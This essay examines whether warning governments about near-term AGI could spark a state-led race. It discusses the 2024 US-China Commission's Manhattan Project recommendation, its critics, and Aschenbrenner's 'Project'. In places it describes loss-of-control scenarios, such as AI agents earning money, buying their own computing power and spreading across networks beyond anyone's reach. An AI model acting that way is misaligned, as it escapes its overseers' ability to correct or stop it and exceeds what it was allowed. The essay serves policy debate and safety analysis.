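# The Risk That Warning Governments of Imminent AGI Starts a Manhattan Project Race

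## The worry and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some researchers inside and outside those companies expect it within a few years and fear that it could escape human control. People who hold both beliefs have a reason to warn governments, but some hesitate to do so.

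People who might warn governments about AGI hesitate because a briefing meant to produce caution must first convince officials that AGI is near and powerful, which is also a reason to build it first. Officials who think AGI is distant or weak have no reason to act. But an official who accepts that AGI is near and powerful and ignores the rest of the briefing may want a crash programme, and the people who gave the warning will have helped start the race they feared. Such a programme is usually called a Manhattan Project, after the American effort to build the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it, recommended one for AGI. Max Tegmark (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI development, called the idea a "suicide race".

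Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes events from the second week of September 2026 that show both ways of hearing the news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said he was leaving because his employer and its competitor OpenAI were racing towards systems that people might be unable to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. On the same day as Coxon's announcement, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". Bessent was not necessarily answering Coxon, and an official could hold his view without having heard a safety warning. But he reasoned as hesitant advocates expect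 officials to, believing the stakes were enormous and taking that as a reason to keep going.

### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI, according to Axios, defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A system would meet this second definition if it could draft a treaty, repair a bank's software, design a drug trial and do most other cognitive work as well as leading professionals. The looseness of the term can weaken warnings. A few people already maintain that AGI has arrived, and an official who hears this and sees no great change in the world may discount the next warning.

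Someone has short timelines if they think AGI will probably arrive within a few years, such as a person in 2026 who expects it by 2029. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, the combined estimate of 2,778 AI experts was a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved closer, and many now expect AGI within a decade, which is still longer than a short timeline.

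Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field. A system that worked out in a month the physics that would take physicists fifty years would qualify if it were as far ahead in almost every other field. Superintelligence is relevant to AGI because AI that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors, so the time between the two might be short.

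Loss of control means that AI systems act against their makers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also counts cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts its definition. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a scenario in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's reach.

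A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival, or coalition of rivals, could resist its holder. A state whose AI could find and disable every enemy missile submarine and launcher at once would have one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the term "decisive military advantage" and sets two conditions for superintelligence to confer it. The gain in military capability must be sudden, because other states could match a gradual one, and it must break rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether either condition would hold. Rendall and colleagues report political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

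A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to others, who respond in kind and leave everyone less safe. If the United States started a secret AGI programme purely out of fear of falling behind, China might see it as a bid for dominance and start its own, and both would then have less time to make their systems safe.

### The original Manhattan Project

The United States, with Britain and Canada, ran the Manhattan Project during the Second World War to make the first nuclear weapons. American work began modestly in 1939, the year Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. The US Army took charge in 1942, and its Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan District. Leslie Groves, an Army officer, directed the project from that year until 1946. The government classified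 the work as top secret. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion, or between $28 billion and $37 billion in 2025 money, depending on the price index. More than 90% of the money went on building factories and producing fissile material, and the rest on developing and making the weapons. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Army disbanded the Manhattan District two years later.

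### The main parties

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known advocate of an American-led push to superintelligence. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the government will come to take AGI seriously, as it did the atomic bomb, once most leading scientists believe in it. Semafor reported that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project".

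Opponents of such a project propose different alternatives. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote a paper with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They propose deterrence between the powers, according to Fortune (2025). Katzke and Futerman argue for an agreement, with verification, under which states would not pursue superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants the world to build the ability to halt dangerous AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two MIRI staff members, sets out this position at length. A looser group of safety researchers and forecasters, many of whom write on forums such as LessWrong, disagree about whether alerting officials helps any of these causes.

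### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the worry runs as follows.

1. A warning convinces officials that AGI is near and powerful.
2. Officials take the warning mainly as news about power and rivals, and much less as news about loss of control.
3. They respond with a state-led race to build AGI first.
4. That race is worse than what would have happened otherwise.
5. The officials would not soon have reached the same belief without the warning.

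The conclusion is that warning governments does net harm, or does so unless the people who give the warning shape it differently.

Someone who gives each of the five claims a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together a chance of about 17%. A one-in-six chance of hastening a race that might end in catastrophe is still serious enough to worry about. But the other possible outcomes matter too, including those in which the warning does some good.

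If the warning does not convince officials, it gives them no reason to race, and it does little harm or good. Katzke and Futerman treat awareness as a condition of any race, since a state that does not know what superintelligence could do has no motive to pursue it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. In their view, this disbelief makes a preventive war over AI less likely but also leads states to underrate the danger of losing control.

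Officials may also accept only part of the warning. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting between two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. The participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous systems could pose serious risks, but they regarded timelines as uncertain and the concept of AGI as contested. Officials who share this view might support precautions without accepting that AGI is imminent, which is the claim that makes a race attractive.

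The warning works if officials believe the forecast and also understand the danger. Katzke and Futerman give a reason why they should understand it. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a great power. A state that lost control of such a system would therefore face a threat to its own existence, so the assumption behind the race is also an argument against it. On this view, the harmful response comes from officials who believe the forecast but overlook the danger.

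Advocates fear that governments will usually absorb only half of the warning, hearing that AGI would be powerful but not that humans could lose control of it. One reason is that power is easier to explain than loss of control. Another is what advocates call an attention hazard, the harm that can come from drawing an actor's attention to a possibility it had overlooked. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, offers some support. It treats *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a group of forecasters dramatised the risks of fast AI progress, as a collection of national security fears common in the defence community, such as the fear that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. But the essay is a critic's interpretation of the scenario and doesn't document how any official reacted to it.

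The feared harm does not follow if officials worry about rivals but do not start a state-led race. They could instead, for example, require stricter security at AI companies, control chip exports, or pursue the deterrence that Schmidt and his co-authors favour. American conduct so far also does not look like single-minded racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 processors to China under certain conditions.

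Katzke and Futerman argue that informed and rational states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, what officials believe about China may do more to start a race than what they believe about AGI. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign in public that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. If a briefer forecasts AGI and adds that China is racing, the second claim may therefore be the more dangerous one. The forecast date also affects the pressure to race. According to a Lawfare commentary on Aschenbrenner's predictions, desperate acts to win by 2027 become unnecessary if scientists and policymakers have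 a decade.

Provoking a state-led race does net harm only if that race is worse than what would happen otherwise. Barnett and Scher rate four possible paths by their own judgement. They give a US national project a high risk of loss of control, of war and of a bad political order becoming permanent (lock-in), and a low risk of misuse by malicious actors. They give private development under light regulation a high risk of loss of control and misuse, and a medium risk of war and lock-in. They rate an internationally coordinated halt low on every risk except lock-in. On these ratings, a national project looks much worse than a halt. Compared with the private race that already exists, it is worse on war and lock-in, better on misuse, and equal on loss of control, the danger safety advocates fear most.

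Some would go further and welcome the project. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. Sarah Kreps, in a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that speeding up AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. People who agree with either of them could accept that warnings lead to a race and see that as a reason to give more warnings.

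Staying silent does not prevent a race if officials would soon have come to believe that AGI is imminent anyway. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that calls for deeper government involvement in securing AI research, says people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's writing brought the idea to a wide audience. By September 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were openly talking about the arrival of AGI. Officials who follow the news would probably learn little from a private briefing.

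Governments can hear a claim, however, without believing it. In a LessWrong discussion titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one contributor replied that it clearly did not, because a government that grasped what the companies were saying would be rushing to nationalise or ban their work. That inference is shaky, since governments can believe something and still be slow, divided or unsure what to do, but it shows why people still dispute whether governments believe the claim. The effect of a warning also depends on how much earlier it makes officials believe. Two months changes less than two years, and governments can use the extra time to negotiate as well as to race.

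### Staying silent, or speaking with care

People who accept the worry can draw a strong or a weak conclusion from it. The strong conclusion is to say nothing to governments. It depends on all five premises and two further assumptions. The first is that no available wording could change how officials take the news. The second is that other people will keep quiet too, because one adviser's silence achieves little while company executives announce AGI to the press.

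The weak conclusion is to warn governments, but to choose the audience, content and request carefully. An adviser might approach legislators who work on safety rules before approaching military planners, explain how a developer could lose control of its own system, and ask for something specific, such as incident reporting or talks on verification, so that officials do not have to guess what the warning calls for. This conclusion assumes only that officials' reactions depend partly on how they hear the news. The case for it is stronger if they will hear about AGI anyway, because a careful briefing would then compete with careless ones.

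*Are you really in a race?* draws lessons of this weaker kind from Szilard and from Daniel Ellsberg, the American nuclear war planner who later turned against the arms race. The essay's author advises experts to make sure a race exists before they act on it, to be wary when others stress secrecy, and not to give up their influence too easily. An adviser could follow this advice and still brief a government, but would first have to find out what the rival was doing.

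## The 2024 commission recommendation for an AGI programme

In November 2024 an official US commission recommended the kind of Manhattan Project-style AGI programme that hesitant advocates fear. Some of them took this as a sign that their warnings had backfired. They would be right only if a warning about AGI helped produce the recommendation, so its origin matters as much as its content.

### What the Commission asked for

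The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) reports to Congress every year on how economic ties with China affect American security. Its 12 members can propose laws but cannot pass them or fund a programme. Commission member Michael Kuiken said in ChinaTalk's podcast *The China Commission's Report* that congressional staff focus on the most urgent problems, the "alligators closest to the boat", while the Commission looks at problems that are further off. Many of its proposals therefore try to interest Congress in an issue early.

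The commissioners sent USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) to the leaders of both chambers on 19 November, with 32 recommendations. They chose ten as the most important and put AGI first. They recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." an AGI capability. They also asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign funded multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to direct the secretary of defence to give a "DX rating" to items in what they called the artificial intelligence ecosystem.

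Multiyear contracts matter because Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time. A company that has to borrow heavily to build a data centre will be more willing to do so if the government has promised to use it for five years than if the promise expires with the next budget.

All 12 members, from both parties, voted to approve the report. They voted on the whole document, so the vote does not show how strongly each member wanted an AGI programme. But the programme was first on the report's list of recommendations, and the members also agreed on which ten recommendations to highlight.

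The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that could do the work of a competent accountant, translator and chemist, and everything else about as well, would meet the first standard but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. Congress would need to know which goal it was funding, because a programme that aimed only at human-level AI could stop there and check whether its system was under control, whereas one that aimed to beat the best humans at everything would have to go further.

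The commissioners did not specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the project. They also attached no safety conditions, such as tests of whether an AGI would obey its operators, a point at which work should pause, or research on control. They did address safety testing elsewhere in the report, where they asked Congress to order an investigation into the safety certificates of consumer products and medical devices imported from China.

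### What a DX rating would do

The Defense Priorities and Allocations System lets the US government put its defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. DX is the system's highest rating, and a supplier that receives a DX order has to fill it first. Suppose a chipmaker had promised its next 100,000 processors to a cloud company, and the AGI programme then placed a DX order for 60,000. The programme would get its 60,000 first, and the cloud company would have to wait for its full order.

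Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, examined the proposal in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in the week it came out. He wrote that the rating would put the government first in line for every graphics processor that Nvidia sells, though it would not let the government seize private property. He read the same priority as covering processors already running in American data centres, the models of any company doing AGI research, the services of companies that collect training data, and equipment such as industrial transformers. He thought this came close to "command-and-control powers" over any resource the government judged necessary.

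The effect of a priority rating would depend on how the secretary of defence defined the AI ecosystem, because the Commission did not define it. A rating that covered only chips and electrical equipment for one project would disturb the market far less than one that also covered finished models. Either would mostly move scarce goods between buyers, since factories cannot quickly make many more advanced chips. The government's chosen developers would speed up and others would slow down, which would help turn a competition among companies into a national project.

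Kuiken described a less intrusive approach to Axios in February 2025. He said the Commission had left the details to the executive branch, and that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies. He described the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project as contracts with industry too. His description fits the Commission's request for contracting authority better than its request for a DX rating, which would also bind suppliers that did not want to take part.

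### Where the idea came from

Kuiken also told Axios that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners. He said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. He said they should not rely on the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

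He recalled this last argument when the interviewer asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had startled American officials and investors in January 2025. But he had made the argument before the Commission published its report in 2024, so DeepSeek cannot have prompted the recommendation. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that the news was well timed because the new administration was reviewing its export controls.

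None of Kuiken's stated reasons depends on a date for AGI or on a belief that AGI is dangerous. An official could arrive at all of them by reading what AI companies say about their plans. Aschenbrenner's essays, published earlier that year, may also have reached the commissioners, but neither the recommendation nor Kuiken's account of its origin credits them.

According to ChinaTalk, Kuiken worked in Congress for two decades, including as senior national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, who later appointed him to the Commission. He also helped to run the Senate's AI Insight Forums in 2023, a series of meetings led by Schumer between senators and outside experts, with sessions on safeguards and on national security. He would have had many chances to hear about catastrophic risk, and about Chinese competition from executives and defence experts who wanted more government money for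 AI. It is unclear which of these arguments persuaded him, or whether he had formed his view before the forums began.

Neither the Commission's text nor Kuiken's interview cites a safety warning as a cause of the recommendation. An indirect influence remains possible, because safety researchers were among the first people to take AGI seriously, and companies and officials may have picked up the idea from them. In 2024 the Commission also took testimony from 59 expert witnesses at six public hearings, one of them on emerging technologies, and received further briefings, some classified, from officials and outside experts. Showing that a warning was decisive would require a commissioner's statement, a briefing record or a draft that cited one. Without such evidence, the recommendation is not a proven case of a warning that backfired.

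The interview with Kuiken is better evidence of how an official who already believes in AGI may respond to the danger. The interviewer asked whether he thought the concern that humans could lose control of AGI was real. He answered that he would rather the US government had the capability, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He added that there were risks along the way that people would have to confront. Most of his answer was about which country should own AGI. He did not address the possibility that nobody could control the system, in which case its owner's nationality would offer little protection.

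Schriver responded similarly when asked about regulation. He did not think the administration was "completely allergic" to rules in this field, and the lack of them did not concern him yet. He said he would worry more if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead.

When asked about danger, both men answered by comparing countries, as people who worry that warnings could start a race would expect. But they were defending a published proposal to a journalist, and people in that position seldom concede much. They might have responded differently to a private briefing before the Commission voted.

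### The missing justification

Ball's main complaint was that the commissioners had not argued for their most important proposal. He found the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" nowhere else in the report of nearly 800 pages, although its third chapter surveys the competition between the United States and China in AI and other technologies. That chapter describes a close contest, and The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quoted the Commission's judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. A close contest over batteries, quantum computers and AI might justify a lot of public spending, but the commissioners did not explain why it called for a crash programme to build one particular kind of AI.

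Ball suspected that somebody had inserted the recommendation late. He thought its prose did not match the rest of the report, citing the claim that AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quoted the same verb, but the Commission's published summary has "surpass", so an early version of the text probably contained the mistake. The word is thin evidence of a late insertion. The absence of any supporting discussion is much stronger evidence, and Kuiken's later account also fits a late insertion, since he said he had brought the idea to his colleagues himself.

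Ball also guessed that the proposal was a trial balloon, meant to make the idea respectable and to test public reaction. Kuiken's interview suggests otherwise. He spoke of getting the project "off the ground and running", and the commissioners were still taking the report to lawmakers and officials three months after its release.

Ball then listed questions he thought the Commission should have answered, starting with whether AGI would be a weapon at all. Many of the report's military uses of AI, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, did not seem to him to depend on very large general models. He suggested AGI might be more like electricity or the computer, which every modern army needs but nobody regards as a weapon in itself. A Manhattan Project for electricity would have made little sense. If AGI is similar, the advantage would go to the country that used it best across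 its economy and armed forces, and being first to build it would matter less.

But the comparison with electricity is limited because AGI, unlike an electricity network, might help to design its successor. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage rely on that difference, which Ball did not discuss here.

He also doubted that the programme would need the enormous data centres its supporters envisaged. Scaling laws describe how a language model gets better at predicting text as its developers add data, computing power and size. Each further improvement requires far more of these than the last, and Ball expected larger models to become more reliable at difficult tasks without producing genius-level insights. As an alternative, he pointed to OpenAI's o1 model, which used more computing power to answer questions and less for training.

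Some later evidence supports him. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by one of the Commission's policy analysts, found that developers improved their models in 2025 through better architectures and better refinement after initial training, without relying on greater size. That weakens the case for building the largest possible data centre, but it gives no reason to think AI progress will slow.

Private spending raises another problem for the proposal. Ball thought the government might have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, against less than $40 billion by China's main cloud providers, although a Bank of America estimate put China's total as high as $98 billion. American companies were therefore already spending on the scale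 of a national project. A supporter could still say that the government would provide what money cannot quickly buy, such as priority access to equipment, secrecy and a single direction. But each of these has drawbacks that the commissioners did not weigh.

Ball thought the United States might even lose such a race. He quoted the industry analyst Dylan Patel, who believed China could build a very large data centre within months and put a million imported chips in it if its leaders centralised their resources. In Ball's view, America's strength lay in its companies, and a contest between state programmes would favour China.

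His remaining questions were practical.

- Who would lead the project, and would the government merge the leading companies?
- Who would choose between their different technical approaches?
- Could the many foreign researchers at those companies take part?
- Would the military release AGI to the public or keep it?

Ball also noted that the same government was then investigating Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia under competition law and trying to break up Google.

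### Was China racing?

The report did not justify the recommendation, but Jacob Helberg, one of the 12 commissioners, did so on the day of its release. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take this extremely seriously. Anna Tong wrote in the Reuters article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commissioners had stressed government-industry partnerships but had given no specific investment strategies.

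Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers the AI race, searched the report for evidence behind Helberg's claim and found none. Its few mentions of AGI were all in passages recommending the American programme. He found summaries of China's wish to lead the world in AI and withstand American restrictions, but a country can want to lead an industry without trying to build AGI.

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a strategy to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the industry and promised new laws and ethical rules. Lovely thought the target looked like ordinary industrial ambition, because market forecasters already expected an industry of roughly that size and anyone who expected AGI to transform the economy would have aimed higher.

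He compared Helberg's claim to the missile gap of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. Later intelligence showed that it was far behind.

Lovely also listed technical mistakes in the report. The staff wrote about "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. He thought a commission whose top recommendation was a race to AGI should have had someone who knew the field read the draft.

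One objection from Lovely's readers was that a plan from 2017 was weak evidence of what China's leaders privately intended in 2024. The strategy was five years older than ChatGPT, most governments had changed their view of AI since then, and a state racing in secret would be unlikely to say so. Lovely had warned against taking public statements at face value, and he did not claim to know that China was not racing. He argued that people who call for a race should produce evidence that one exists, and that the Commission's failure to produce any was itself a reason for doubt.

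That last inference is weaker than the rest of his case, because the Commission receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a classified annex. The public report could have left out evidence of a Chinese AGI programme because it was secret. Kuiken's account makes this less likely. He had asked his colleagues to assume that China might be further ahead than it looked, and he did not tell Axios that he had shown them evidence of such a programme. His warning about the intelligence agencies also implied that they had not reported one.

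Helberg made a factual claim, so evidence can count against it. For instance, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming at AGI (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Kuiken's assumption is harder to shift with evidence because it is a rule for acting when evidence is missing. Someone who follows the rule will treat reassuring reports as a sign that the intelligence agencies might have missed something.

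There is a case for the rule, because intelligence agencies do miss things and a state that waits for proof may find out too late. But if Chinese officials follow the same rule, each side will prepare for a race that neither has seen the other begin. One of Lovely's readers, who disagreed with much of his article, worried about this. He thought China had probably not started racing and that its leaders were deciding whether to, based on how hostile American intentions seemed. If he was right, an official American call for a Manhattan Project would be evidence in favour of racing.

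Others objected that the technical mistakes were beside the point, since a person can confuse the names of AI products and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. The mistakes do not refute the recommendation, but they are a reason not to accept it on the Commission's authority, and the commissioners had offered little other support for it.

### What the Commission did afterwards

In February 2025 Congress was busy with its main budget bill, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later. The Commission's next report, in November 2025, no longer included an AGI programme among its public requests.

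USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) makes 28 recommendations and again identifies the ten that members considered most important. The top recommendation is to create a new agency combining the offices in charge of export controls and sanctions. The second, on "advanced technology competition" between the United States and China, is in the commissioners' classified annex. Its title could cover an AGI programme, but also a plan for chips or quantum computers. The Commission no longer publicly asked for an AGI programme, but it is unclear whether it had changed its mind.

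Turnover does not fully explain the omission. Four of the 12 commissioners, including Helberg, had left by then, but Kuiken had stayed. The members may also have thought they had made their point, or the companies' spending may have made public funding seem less urgent.

The public AI recommendations in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) were mostly meant to slow China down. The commission wanted tracking technology on export-controlled chips. It also wanted Chinese customers to be able to use advanced chips only by renting them through cloud services, whose operators would check customers' identities and report suspected military use. It also asked for a task force on robots and other autonomous systems. A government could adopt all of these recommendations without a state-led effort to build AGI.

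The commissioners later proposed a similar crash programme for quantum computing. They asked Congress to adopt a national goal called "Quantum First", under which the United States would gain a practical advantage in the field by 2030. They argued that whoever led in quantum computing and AI would probably gain a lasting advantage in intelligence and military targeting. For the purposes of the recommendation, they presumed that China was "actively racing" to build quantum computers able to break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work.

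This was Kuiken's reasoning about AGI, and the text now included it. Any gap in what Washington knew about Chinese work would fit the presumption that China was hiding that work.

The quantum proposal was better prepared than the AGI proposal had been. The commissioners set a deadline and named three target uses, in codebreaking, drug discovery and materials science. They also asked for a new institute to write quantum software. Some of them had visited companies and universities in southern California to learn about the technology. Nobody was warning that quantum computers might escape human control, so the Commission could evidently call for a race based only on its views of China and first-mover advantage. This weakens the idea that the Commission needed a safety warning to propose an AGI race.

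In March 2026 Luong repeated the 2024 definition of AGI and compared it with the Chinese idea of "general AI", a term often translated into English as "artificial general intelligence". She said that in Chinese documents the term means AI with broad abilities, and that officials who use it are mainly interested in raising factory productivity and adapting models to particular industries. An American who reads such a document in translation could easily mistake an industrial policy for a race to build superhuman AI.

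Luong described a Chinese strategy built on cheap, openly published models and rapid use across the economy. She left open whether China's leaders preferred this strategy or had adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. In a later glossary of AI terms, the Commission summarised her paper as saying that the two countries were pursuing "fundamentally different theories" of how to lead in AI. If so, an American AGI programme would be an attempt to win a race that was not China's main focus. Luong still thought the contest would shape the balance of power for decades, and she warned that the United States could lose users and influence over technical standards even while its models stayed ahead.

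Kuiken's emphasis had shifted by August 2026, when he called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to a Chinese outlet's account of a Reuters interview, 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). The Commission had just published a study of how China collects industrial data that AI developers cannot gather from the internet and uses it to train robots and other systems. In late July he had led the Commission's first delegation to China in seven years, and he later complained that the Chinese side had not arranged many of the meetings he wanted. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, said in the same article that Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. A Chinese official who sees it that way would have little reason to dismiss its call for an AGI race as speculation, but one who understood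 that the Commission can only advise Congress might not take the call for American policy either.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) followed on 18 November, with Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. Two of its ten chapters cover China's technology ambitions, one on data and the other on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from silicon wafer to finished model. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting, the Commission's main findings on AI concern hardware. The Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips, Chinese companies were using such chips through data centres in countries like Malaysia, and China still had much less computing power than the United States, mainly because of export controls.

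The Commission made 30 recommendations this time. 聯合新聞網's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, mentioned measures to protect sensitive data, strengthen chip production and help Taiwan withstand Chinese pressure. It named only a few of the 30, so the absence of AGI from the article is not evidence that the Commission has given up on an AGI programme.

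## What counts as a Manhattan Project response

The commissioners asked for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme without explaining which features of the original they wanted to copy. Others have used the name for research on AI safety, for a federal effort to speed up science, and for a merger of the leading AI companies under government control. These policies would affect a race in very different ways, so the risk that a warning starts a race depends on which of them it prompts.

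### Four tests

A programme is state-directed if officials decide what developers build and when, regardless of who owns the companies or equipment. A privately owned company can build what the government orders, and a government can own a supercomputer but let scientists choose how to use it.

Concentration of resources means moving money, researchers and computing power from competing efforts into one. Even a very large subsidy would not meet this criterion if it were shared among twenty rival companies.

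To count as a Manhattan Project response, a programme must aim to get AGI before a rival does. A programme that used AI to design better batteries would not count, however much it cost.

Secrecy means the government limits who may know the methods and results. It is the least essential of the four tests, because a state can race in public, as the United States did in going to the Moon. But secrecy makes a race harder to stop, because rivals cannot check what a secret programme is doing and outside scientists cannot point out its mistakes.

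### From contracts to command

Possible government responses run from light to heavy, depending on how many decisions the state takes away from companies.

1. Contracts and subsidies. The government buys AI services or helps to pay for data centres, and the companies go on competing and choosing what to build.
2. Priority ratings, such as DX. The government speeds up favoured projects but does not have to run them.
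3. Security rules. The government tells companies how to vet staff, guard their models and protect their buildings. The companies still decide what to train.
4. Compulsory joint work. Officials approve the most ambitious training runs, and companies must share plans or carry out the work on government sites.
5. Merged laboratories under government command. One organisation does the most advanced work and answers to officials.

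The order reflects only how much the state directs AI development, so a policy's place in it does not show the policy's aim or how close it is to a race. Strict security rules, for example, might slow researchers down, while a generous subsidy with no conditions might speed them up.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gives the fullest description of a programme that would pass all four tests. He calls it "The Project" and predicts that some form of it will exist by 2027 or 2028. He expects the response to AI to resemble the response to Covid-19 in the spring of 2020, when American officials first played down the virus and then, within weeks, shut down much of the country while Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. After a few years of surprising progress in AI, a system might help novices make a biological weapon, or investigators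 might discover that Chinese spies had infiltrated a leading laboratory, and officials would act all at once. He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

Aschenbrenner doesn't think the military will necessarily employ the researchers. The government might deal with AI companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud providers. He expects the laboratories to merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The blogger Philipp Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, described this as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. That overstates the change in ownership Aschenbrenner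 has in mind, but the state would still direct the work.

The Project that Leopold Aschenbrenner describes would have to build superintelligence, protect it from theft, use it to defend the country against new weapons, and stop terrorists and hostile states from building their own. Its leaders would also have to make safety decisions under pressure. In one of his examples, researchers see ambiguous signs that the next system might misbehave and want to delay training by three months, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He thinks regulation is too slow for such decisions and that companies have the wrong incentives, though he is not confident that a government would make them well.

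He departs from the original Manhattan Project on one point, which is that Congress would know the Project existed, though its research would be secret. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the original, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new Project's key officials.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner explains why he thinks democracies must reach superintelligence first. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three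 years in superintelligence could be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

Unlike China, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, and that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch. His answer depends on forecasts about weapons that nobody has built, and James Fearon doubts whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear forces.

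He also fears that a dictatorship could use robot police and soldiers who always obey to remove the threat of a coup or popular revolt, letting its ruler stay in power indefinitely. He says he does not know what China's leaders intend, but that their record gives him no reason to take the risk.

He argues that a longer lead leaves more time for safety. A country two months ahead would have no time to stop and fix a dangerous system, whereas a country two years ahead could spend six months on it and still be in front. Once an American victory was certain, he would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if it gave up its own superintelligence effort. He rejects an earlier treaty because the advantage from cheating would be too great. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so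 a few hidden extras would not have changed much. With AI, he thinks a few months of secret work might be decisive.

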